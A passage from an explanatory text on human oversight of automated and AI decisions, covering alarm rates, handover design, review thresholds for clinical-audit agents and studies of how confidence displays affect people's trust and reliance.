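A person gets about 58 alarms a day. Nine of them flag bad decisions, and one more bad decision raises no alarm. At five minutes per alarm, checking them takes almost five hours. Under the cost rule for handovers, a 15% chance of a bad decision may well justify each interruption, but a person who learns that about five in six alarms are false may start ignoring them.

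Improving the model without improving the confidence signal raises the share of alarms that are false. If only one decision in 1,000 is bad, the person still gets about 51 alarms a day, but on average fewer than one is real, so they check about 56 alarms for each bad decision they find.

A signal that catches fewer bad decisions can therefore prevent more harm. A stricter setting might flag 70% of bad decisions and 1% of good ones, producing about 17 alarms a day, 7 of them real. If people recognise the problem in 60% of real alarms when they get 58 alarms a day, but in 90% when they get 17, they stop 5.4 bad decisions a day under the original setting and 6.3 under the stricter one. These recognition rates are invented, and different rates could reverse the result. Only a test in which people answer alarms at the planned rate can show which setting stops more bad decisions.

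Checking can also worsen performance even when there are no false alarms. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer assistance, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve each action by default. Anthropic found in 2026 that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Blockchain News reports that this share rises to over 40% by the time users reach 750 sessions, and that experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

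So experienced users seem to approve fewer steps in advance and interrupt more often while the agent works. They may be using their attention sensibly, or they may be tired of approving each step. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek Courier, adds that some users may simply be changing a default that never suited them. People who persist for 750 sessions probably also differ from those who give up after ten. The figures also don't show how many harmful actions either group let through, which a designer would need to know before counting approval as a safeguard.

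### Choosing how much a person reviews

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a procedure for setting the amount of review. The owner states how reliable the agent and its reviewers must be together, and the procedure looks for the cheapest confidence threshold that achieves this. If the agent keeps a share $c$ of the cases and gets a share $a$ of those right, and reviewers get a share $a_h$ of the rest right, the combined reliability is

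$$R=c\,a+(1-c)\,a_h$$

If every review costs the same, the cheapest threshold is the one that sends the fewest cases to a person.

Chatrath and colleagues tried this with 16 systems on 750 clinical audits. In a typical audit, the agent reads a patient's record, decides whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and states its confidence. They used half the cases to choose each threshold and the other half to test it. A system qualified only if the 95% lower bound on its reliability in the test was at least 76%.

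| System | Accuracy alone | Cases sent to review | Reliability with review | Lower bound | Reviewer success needed to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | Cannot qualify |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate, but Sonnet's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better (an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.60), so it needs about a quarter less review. GLM-5.2 sent so few cases to review that even perfect reviewers could not have raised its lower bound to 76%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values, and no threshold that let it decide any cases itself met the requirement on the first half of the data, so it qualified only by sending every case to a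 person.

Choosing a threshold that just meets the target is risky. When Chatrath and colleagues aimed five points above the target, 95% of the thresholds they chose across a range of targets passed the test, compared with 46% without this margin.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that human reviewers would get 90% of cases right, rather than having people review them. Every reliability figure in the table depends on this assumption, which also means that review cannot raise any system's reliability above 90%. At a reliability target of 85%, every system had to send more than nine cases in ten to a person.

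The last column of the table is the most useful for an owner who doubts the 90% figure. If reviewers dealing with a long queue got only 75% right, Sonnet 5 would still qualify and GPT-5.4 would not. This is probably because reviewers have more errors to correct in Sonnet's flagged cases, and they waste less time on answers that were already right. A rough calculation, which assumes each model was as accurate on the test half as on the first half, suggests that Sonnet had answered about 46% of its flagged cases correctly and GPT-5.4 about 64%.

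The audits are an easy setting for a person because the agent has finished before anyone reviews its work and there is no deadline. Changing the threshold also doesn't change what the agent did, so one set of recorded runs is enough to compare every threshold. For a controller, each policy needs its own trials or simulations because stepping in changes what happens next, as Chatrath and colleagues say of any intervention during a run. Those trials should include real operators, since the last premise concerns their success rate on the flagged cases.

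### What a handover has to convey

An operator who gets only a confidence number has to find out everything else while the tank warms up. A useful request contains at least four things:

| Information | Example from the plant |
|---|---|
| State | Hour five of eight, tank at 84 degrees and rising by 0.3 a minute, model still in control |
| Reason | Signal fell from 0.97 to 0.62 after a log entry about a new feed supplier |
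| Time left | After nine minutes, the conventional supervisor can no longer keep the tank below 88 degrees |
| If nobody responds | The conventional supervisor takes over in five minutes |

The reason should point to something the operator can check, such as the log entry, because a model that has misread the entry will repeat the mistake in its summary. Bainbridge adds that operators who disagree with a computer need to be able to trace its decisions back to the point where they stop agreeing. The request should therefore link to the earlier targets and the measurements behind them.

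The physical process determines how much time is left, and the program has to act before it runs out. An operator who is in another building, asleep or busy with a more serious alarm may take minutes to respond, so the system also needs an automatic fallback. The regulation for cars lets the system keep driving while it waits for the driver. In the plant, however, a low confidence signal casts doubt on the model, so it will often be better to switch to the conventional supervisor immediately and then ask the operator. The supervisor may handle an unusual feed poorly, but it only has to keep the tank safe for the twenty minutes or so that the operator needs to understand the batch. The operator can then choose new targets or return control to the model.

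If the person doesn't respond, a software agent should normally not take the action. If requests are approved automatically after a time limit, the model stays in control in the cases where the confidence signal was low. If stopping a task halfway would cause damage, the designer needs to provide a safe stopping point or a way to undo earlier steps before the agent begins the task.

None of this helps with the one bad decision a day that raises no alarm, because an operator who waits for the signal to fall is relying on that signal to reveal the error. If such an error could be serious, the plant still needs a safety condition such as the interlock.

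Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, bring it to a stop in a safe state, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. The article doesn't specify how much time they should have to intervene, so designers will have to measure how long their own operators take.

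## Showing confidence to users and correcting their trust

A switching program acts directly on the confidence signal, so a more accurate signal improves its decisions. When an operator decides instead, the signal helps only if it changes what the operator does in the right cases. An operator should be more ready to step in at a confidence of 0.62 than at 0.97, and calibration doesn't help one who treats the two the same.

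In 2006 McGuirl and Sarter compared showing pilots a decision aid's changing confidence with telling them only its overall reliability. The changing display can improve the match between trust and performance, according to *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023). But in 2020 Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that showing a model's confidence helped people calibrate their trust without by itself improving the decisions they made with the model, according to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025). It also mattered whether the person knew something that could make up for the model's errors. For example, an operator may correctly distrust the model's targets for an unusual feed and still have no better targets to enter.

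### Whether calibration changes what people do

Nizri and colleagues tested the effect of calibration by showing some people a model's calibrated predictions and others the same model's uncalibrated ones. In one experiment, 150 people saw the probability of rain for each of 20 days and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acting as loan officers rated how likely they were to approve each of 20 loans, saw the model's estimate of how likely the borrower was to repay, and could then change their rating. After each case they learned the outcome and rated their trust in the model.

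Calibrating the model cut its calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain predictions and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loan predictions. It did not significantly change reported trust, and people's ratings followed the predictions about as closely as before.

The trust result is unsurprising, because participants could hardly have noticed the improvement. Over 20 days, even a perfectly calibrated rain forecast typically differs from the share of rainy days by about 8 percentage points by chance. An operator who watches the plant's signal for months has far more evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how that operator's trust would develop.

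The result about actions is also weaker evidence than it seems. The measure was the correlation between each person's ratings and the model's predictions. Calibration used a curve that never decreases, so it left the predictions in almost the same order. Someone who is more willing to cancel when the prediction is higher will therefore have a similar correlation with calibrated or uncalibrated predictions. Calibration matters most when a decision depends on a threshold, such as the plant's 0.96, and correlation barely reflects its effect there.

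Maximizing the correlation isn't even the best strategy in the loan task. Participants who gave a rating of 5 gained 10 cents if the borrower repaid and lost 10 cents if not. A rating of 4 halved these amounts, and ratings of 1 and 2 worked like 5 and 4 with the gains and losses reversed. If the probability of repayment is $p$, a rating of 5 earns $10(2p-1)$ cents on average and a rating of 4 earns half as much, so the best policy is to answer 5 whenever $p$ is above one half and 1 whenever it is below. A person who matched the rating to the probability would have a higher correlation but a smaller bonus on average. Nizri and colleagues don't report how good the decisions were, so it's unknown whether calibration improved them.

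They got a larger effect by distorting the calibrated numbers. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. The theory describes the weight of a stated probability as

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With $\gamma=0.71$, a value fitted to people in the United States, people treat a stated 90% as if it were 79%. The correction applies roughly the inverse, so a true 79% is displayed as about 90%. People's ratings then followed the predictions significantly more closely than with the model that was only calibrated, in both tasks, but their reported trust still didn't change.

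Some of this increase could come from the wider spread of the more extreme numbers. Nizri and colleagues included a control group that saw similar numbers followed by random outcomes, and its correlation was lower. But that group could see that the forecasts were worthless and had good reason to ignore them, so its lower correlation doesn't rule out this explanation.

The correction also deliberately makes the displayed confidence inaccurate. Nizri and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which overstating a model's confidence improved the accuracy of people's final decisions. This can help where people underuse good advice. In the plant, however, the inverse curve turns a true 0.90 into 0.97, and an operator who takes 0.97 at face value will leave the model in control when handing over would be better.

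### Trust, reliance and accuracy move separately

Three studies from 2026 looked at other information a designer might show. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini, and half of the answers were wrong. Some people saw no uncertainty scores, and others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on uncertain words.

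In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced trivia players competed in teams with 16 AI agents. On some questions, a team gave its own answer, saw two agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then chose a final answer.

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to rate 15 predictions from a program that classifies skin lesions. They varied what people learned beforehand about the program's limitations.

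| Study | What people saw | Reported trust | Reliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nizri and colleagues | Calibrated or uncalibrated predictions | No significant difference | Actions followed predictions about equally closely | Not reported |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Uncertainty at three levels of detail, or none | No significant difference in confidence in the model | More agreement with shaded words, less checking with scored steps | No significant difference |
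| Gor and colleagues | Agents' answers, confidence and explanations | Not compared | Teams mostly adopted correct answers | Rose from 42.8% to 81.7% |
| Ventura and colleagues | Different disclosures about limitations | Some effect on ratings of single cases, none on a general questionnaire | Not measured | Not measured |

Users in the trivia study saw both the agents' answers and their confidence scores, so the large rise in accuracy doesn't show how much the scores contributed.

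In the medical study, the effect of shading uncertain words becomes clear when right and wrong answers are counted separately:

| Display | People who agreed with a right answer | People who agreed with a wrong answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Scored reasoning steps | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

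A useful signal would raise the first column and lower the second. Shading raised both by about six points, so people relied on the model more, but no more appropriately. The displays also didn't differ significantly in how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

Scoring each reasoning step had a different effect. People clicked a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched the web on 25%, down from 34%. They were also less sure of their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside sources. But accuracy didn't rise, so it's at least as likely that people took the detailed display as a sign that somebody had already checked the answer. An operator with such a panel might call the laboratory less often.

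None of this shows how people respond to an accurate signal. The researchers wanted to test the kind of scores that current models produce, which are often too confident, so they didn't select the scores for accuracy.

In the trivia study, confidence scores were a poor guide when agents disagreed. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Different people had built the agents, so their scores weren't on the same scale. Decisions that teams based on confidence scores were right 52.3% of the time, though this figure rests on few cases because teams cited the scores in only 2.2% of decisions. The problem of mismatched scales is general. A plant that shows the model's 0.93 beside a checker's 0.87 needs to calibrate both against records of the same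 event.

Agreement between the two agents was the reason for 54.8% of players' decisions. Gor and colleagues report that these decisions were always right, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that teams gave up correct answers in more than 10% of cases when both agents agreed on a wrong one. Agreement did more harm when an agent confirmed the players' own mistake. Teams missed only 3.9% of the chances overall to replace their wrong answer with an agent's right one, but they missed 64.5% when the other agent had confirmed the wrong answer. An operator who has misread the log could be equally hard to correct if a second model misreads it too.

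The same teams also had to decide whether an agent could answer without asking them, which is closer to leaving a model in control. Between questions, they could mute an agent for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams earned more points this way than they would have by never muting, according to an estimate of what the muted agents would have done. Only 9% of the decisions came at the best moment, while 73% came too late, after the agent had already lost points, and 18% came too early, by nearly ten questions on average. Trust that lags behind performance would produce the late decisions, and overreaction to one bad mistake could produce the early ones.

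The players got better with practice. When the agents disagreed and one was right, teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament. But the players saw the outcome after each question, and a plant operator waiting for laboratory results does not have that immediate feedback.

### What disclosing limitations does

Ventura and colleagues showed every participant the program's cancer score, a score for how reliable that prediction was, and a map of the parts of the image that mattered most. In the introduction, one group saw no examples, while others saw confident predictions, doubtful ones or both. The group that saw both also learned that slightly rotating or blurring an image could change the prediction a lot.

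Only this last disclosure had much effect. In three of six analyses, which used different measures of performance, it changed how closely people's trust in single predictions matched the program's performance, compared with seeing no examples. Their estimates of accuracy differed in four of six analyses. A general trust questionnaire showed no effect once the researchers accounted for people's earlier attitudes to AI.

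The cases people saw seemed to matter far more. Each participant saw one of five sets of 15 cases, and the choice of set explained about 31% of the variation in how far trust ratings were from the program's performance. This probably overstates how much people noticed about that performance, because the program did better on some sets than on others, so the distance would vary even if everyone gave the same rating. The sets explained only 6.4% of the variation in the ratings themselves.

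The study found no sign that people became better calibrated over the 15 cases, but this is only weak evidence that experience doesn't help, because the researchers couldn't fit a reliable model of calibration over time. Participants also only gave ratings and never had to act on a prediction, so someone who rated their trust at 70 might follow the program every time or never.

### Real conversations

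Laboratory tasks are short, and participants know that someone is watching them. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 pairs of a model's answer and the user's next message, taken from conversations that people had shared or agreed to release. They used a language model to classify the users' messages. In about three quarters of the pairs, the user was responding to something that could be checked. In 28.7% of those pairs, the user either asked for support ("checking") or disputed the answer ("challenging"). In the rest, the user carried on.

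Users checked and challenged answers slightly more often when the answers expressed uncertainty. The ratio of checking to carrying on was 10% higher after these answers, and the ratio of challenging to carrying on was 4% higher. In conversations about technical help, the checking ratio was 8% higher and the challenging ratio was 14% lower. A designer would hope for this pattern, but the effects are small.

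The transcripts can't show whether users' reactions were appropriate, because Biswas and Lin didn't establish which answers were right. They also don't measure trust, since a user who moves on may believe the answer, may have checked it in another window, or may no longer care. The wording didn't necessarily cause the replies, because models may hedge more on hard questions and users may check those more anyway. The study describes what people do after ordinary hedges such as "it might be the driver", which aren't calibrated probabilities. A controlled experiment would be needed to show what an accurate number adds.

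### Cues that depend on the user

If a number that is always on screen has little effect, a system could instead give a cue only when the user seems to trust it too much or too little. Okamura and Yamada proposed this in 2020. Their method infers from a person's choices how reliable they think the system is. Suppose an operator would set good targets for a certain feed 90% of the time but keeps leaving them to a model that succeeds 70% of the time. If the operator wants good batches, this makes sense only if they believe the model succeeds more than 90% of the time. The method compares this implied rate with the real one and gives a cue when they differ.

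Fukuchi and Yamada report that participants in their experiment kept relying too much on the system even though a reliability indicator was always visible. An additional signal, given at the right moment, corrected this. One weakness of the method is that it counts wrong choices regardless of the task, but a person who has just watched the model fail on a new feed may distrust it only for that feed.

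Fukuchi and Yamada therefore trained a neural network to predict the person's next choice from the history of tasks, choices and earlier cues. It makes two predictions of the probability that the person will leave the task to the AI: $r_1$ if the system shows a cue and $r_0$ if it doesn't. If the AI succeeds with probability $p$, the system shows the cue when

$$|r_0-p|-|r_1-p|>\theta$$

where a larger $\theta$ means fewer cues. Say the plant's model has a 0.6 chance of success, and the operator would leave it in control with probability 0.9 without a cue and 0.7 with one. The cue brings reliance 0.2 closer to $p$, so it is worth showing if $\theta$ is 0.1. If the model's chance is 0.95 and the operator's probability would rise only from 0.92 to 0.94, the system stays quiet.

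One experiment tested selective cues about an AI's confidence on people reading distorted letters in 60 images. For each image, a person chose whether to type the letters or let the AI do it. The AI was right about half the time, and much more often on image styles it had been trained on. A network trained on data from 151 people who had received cues at random predicted their choices correctly about 82% of the time. Another 52 people then received selected cues. People's choices got worse as the system dropped more cues at random, but the number of cues made little difference when the system selected which ones to show.

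The difference between the two methods was statistically significant ($p=0.007$) but modest, and the people who received random cues had taken part earlier, so participants weren't randomly assigned to a method. In a pilot test, people relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw its raw confidence than when they saw its estimated probability of success, so the best number for a program to use isn't necessarily the best one to show people. Fukuchi and Yamada think people did worse with the probabilities because they clustered near 0% and 100%.

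However, the method's target is questionable. It tries to make the probability that a person relies on the AI equal to the AI's probability of success. The right choice is to rely on the model exactly when it succeeds. If a model succeeds on 70% of tasks and nobody can tell which, a person who relies on it at random 70% of the time will choose correctly in $0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3$, or 58% of cases, while a person who always relies on it will choose correctly in 70%. The method also ignores the person's own ability. An operator who would succeed only half the time should leave this model in control every time.

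### Measuring both sides at once

In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that estimates the user's trust and its own trustworthiness after every exchange, and responds when the two differ. Fifteen people each used it for tasks in one field (hiring, finance or law), with 144 steps recorded in total.

The machine's score starts from three shares of belief, which add up to 1: that the system is trustworthy, that it is not, and that the evidence doesn't decide. The score is

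$$M=m_{\text{trustworthy}}+\tfrac12\,m_{\text{undecided}}$$

A hidden observer updated the score. The observer sometimes planted a flaw in the chatbot's answer or had it corrected, then recorded the event as good or bad evidence with a severity between 0 and 1. A fusion rule combined this with earlier evidence so that many positive items would not hide strong negative evidence. The score therefore reflects the observer's judgement of each event, not a measured rate of correct answers.

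The user's score comes from whether they accept each answer and from four ratings, which cover the answer's reliability and predictability, their own confidence and how critical the task is. With $b$ for belief that the system is trustworthy, $u$ for uncertainty and $a$ for a starting assumption,

$$H=b+a\,u$$

After $r$ acceptances and $s$ rejections, the accept-or-reject part has $b = r/(2+r+s)$ and $u = 2/(2+r+s)$. For example, three acceptances and one rejection give $b=0.5$ and $u=0.33$. This part has a weight of 0.845 in the final score, and the ratings have a weight of 0.155.

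The program then computed the gap $\Delta=H-M$. A gap above the threshold counted as overtrust, and a gap below the negative of the threshold counted as undertrust. The thresholds were 0.06 for law, 0.07 for finance and 0.08 for hiring, because riskier fields were thought to need a quicker response. In either state, the screen showed a fixed message. The overtrust message read "Please verify the output carefully" and reminded users that the system can make mistakes. The undertrust message told users they could rely on the system. The observer could also instruct the chatbot to explain or correct its answer.

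One person without legal training produced this sequence:

| Step | Event | Machine score | User score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | 0.925 | 0.658 | −0.267 |
| 3 | Observer plants a flaw | 0.730 | 0.658 | −0.072 |
| 4 | User rates the chatbot higher | 0.730 | 0.876 | +0.146 |
| 5 | Observer plants another flaw | 0.492 | 0.876 | +0.384 |
| 6 | User reacts | 0.492 | 0.650 | +0.158 |
| 8 | Chatbot corrects its answer | 0.730 | 0.695 | −0.035 |
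| 9 | User notices an inconsistency | 0.730 | 0.650 | −0.080 |
| 10 | After an explanation | 0.730 | 0.737 | +0.007 |

The gap is largest at step 5, mostly because of timing. The machine's score changes before the user has seen the flawed answer, and the user's score changes only afterwards, so it would be unfair to say the user is overtrusting the machine at that moment.

Across all sessions, the observers degraded the chatbot 25 times, and the user's score didn't change in 16 of those cases. Ding and colleagues conclude that a flaw more often left people's trust unchanged than led them to revise it. They may be right, but exact zeros are odd because, under the published formula, every new acceptance or rejection should move the score at least slightly. The prototype may have recorded no new response at some of these steps, or may have computed the score differently. In either case, we can't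 tell from the count how many people ignored a flaw.

The fixed warnings seem to have had almost no effect. When a warning appeared without any added instruction, the user's score stayed the same in 21 of 26 overtrust steps and 26 of 38 undertrust steps. It also stayed the same in 19 of the 29 steps that counted as well calibrated, where no warning was planned, so scores changed at least as often without a warning as with one. When the observer also had the chatbot explain or correct itself, the user's score changed in 19 of 21 steps, rising in 14 and falling in 5. But the observers chose when to do this, often just after trust had dropped, so we can't conclude from the study that the explanations and corrections caused the changes.

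### Why every session began with "undertrust"

The language model's starting score of 0.925 was its result on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The users' starting scores came from a questionnaire and ranged from 0.540 to 0.746, so the program classified all 15 people as trusting the chatbot too little before it had answered any questions. On average, they had rated their intention to trust the chatbot at 5 out of 7.

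The questionnaire converts an answer $v$ on the seven-point scale to $(v-1)/6$. To be classed as well calibrated at the start, a person would have needed an average answer of about 6.1 in hiring or 6.2 in law. Someone who answered 6 to everything would have scored 0.833 and been classed as undertrusting. The program also added privacy concern and risk aversion to the trust score instead of subtracting them, so worried people appeared more trusting.

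A general test score doesn't measure how well the model drafts a risk analysis from one company's accounts. It also combines everything into one number, so if a user later finds the reasoning sound but the sources poor, the program can't revise one without the other. Starting from such a score in effect encourages people to rely on a system that nobody has yet tested on their task. Ding and colleagues recommend starting from evidence about that task, or leaving the state undefined until there is some.

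### The trouble with subtracting two scores

Ding and colleagues trace several of their problems to the gap itself. Both scores run from 0 to 1, but nothing outside the program fixes what 0.7 means on either scale. The same threshold can therefore be strict in one field and lenient in another. Law had the strictest threshold, but the program would have intervened in only 64% of steps there, compared with 69% in hiring and 82% in finance, because the gaps in law were smaller.

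The subtraction also discards the reason for a difference. A gap of +0.2 may mean that the user has missed a flaw or that the observer has judged a harmless flaw too severely, and these call for opposite responses. Ding and colleagues argue that a program should keep and compare the evidence behind each score. They add that finding out which side is wrong requires an outside reference, such as a choice between options whose quality is already known.

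The gap between a user's trust and the machine's score can close without the user's trust becoming better calibrated. Ding and colleagues propose corrections as the response to overtrust because corrections narrowed the gap in all six overtrust steps where observers used them, while explanations that added background did so in one of four. But observers recorded the corrections as good evidence about the machine, which raised its score, and in three of the six steps the user's trust rose as well. This is fine if the correction makes the system more reliable. If it repairs one answer and the next is just as likely to be wrong, the program reports success even though the user is as exposed to error as before.

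The plant's engineers could avoid part of this by asking the operator to estimate the same probability as the signal does, namely that the tank will stay below 88 degrees for the next hour if the model stays in control. Suppose the signal reads 0.80 and the operator estimates 0.95. The two estimates can now be compared, but the difference of 0.15 doesn't show which is right. If the tank stayed below 88 degrees in 94 of the last 100 such cases, the signal was too low, and a warning about overtrust would have made the operator's estimates less accurate.

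### Whether agreement measures trust

Most of these experiments infer trust from behaviour, usually from how often people agree with a model. Critics object that agreement isn't trust, which follows from Lee and See's distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. In many cases agreement isn't reliance either. Suppose an operator and a model each make the right yes-or-no decision 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. An operator who never looks at the model's answer will still agree with it in 82% of cases ($0.81$ when both are right plus $0.01$ when both are wrong).

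A counterargument is that asking people about their trust is no better. Nizri and colleagues expected that people would find it hard to put their level of trust into words and that their actions might reveal it more accurately. In their experiments, the distorted probabilities changed what people did but not their answers to the trust question. Ventura and colleagues asked separately about trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. Correlations between the answers ranged from 0.87 to 0.93, so people were apparently reporting the same general impression each time.

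This reply shows that questionnaires are a coarse measure of trust, but it doesn't show that agreement measures trust. If people's actions change and their stated trust doesn't, their trust may have changed unnoticed, or they may have reacted to a more extreme number. For safety, the operator's behaviour matters more than their attitudes, because the tank's temperature depends on the targets it receives. Attitudes matter when conditions change, because they help predict whether the operator will keep relying on the model when its supplier replaces it or a new feed arrives.

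Better study designs can at least distinguish relying on the AI from happening to agree with it. Gor and colleagues recorded each team's answer before showing the agents' answers, so they could see when a team switched. Fukuchi and Yamada had people choose between themselves and the AI before seeing what it would answer. In the plant, operators can't write down their own targets every five minutes, but they could do so for a small random share of the model's decisions. The engineers could then count how often operators give up good targets for the model's bad ones, and how often they keep bad targets when the model's are good.
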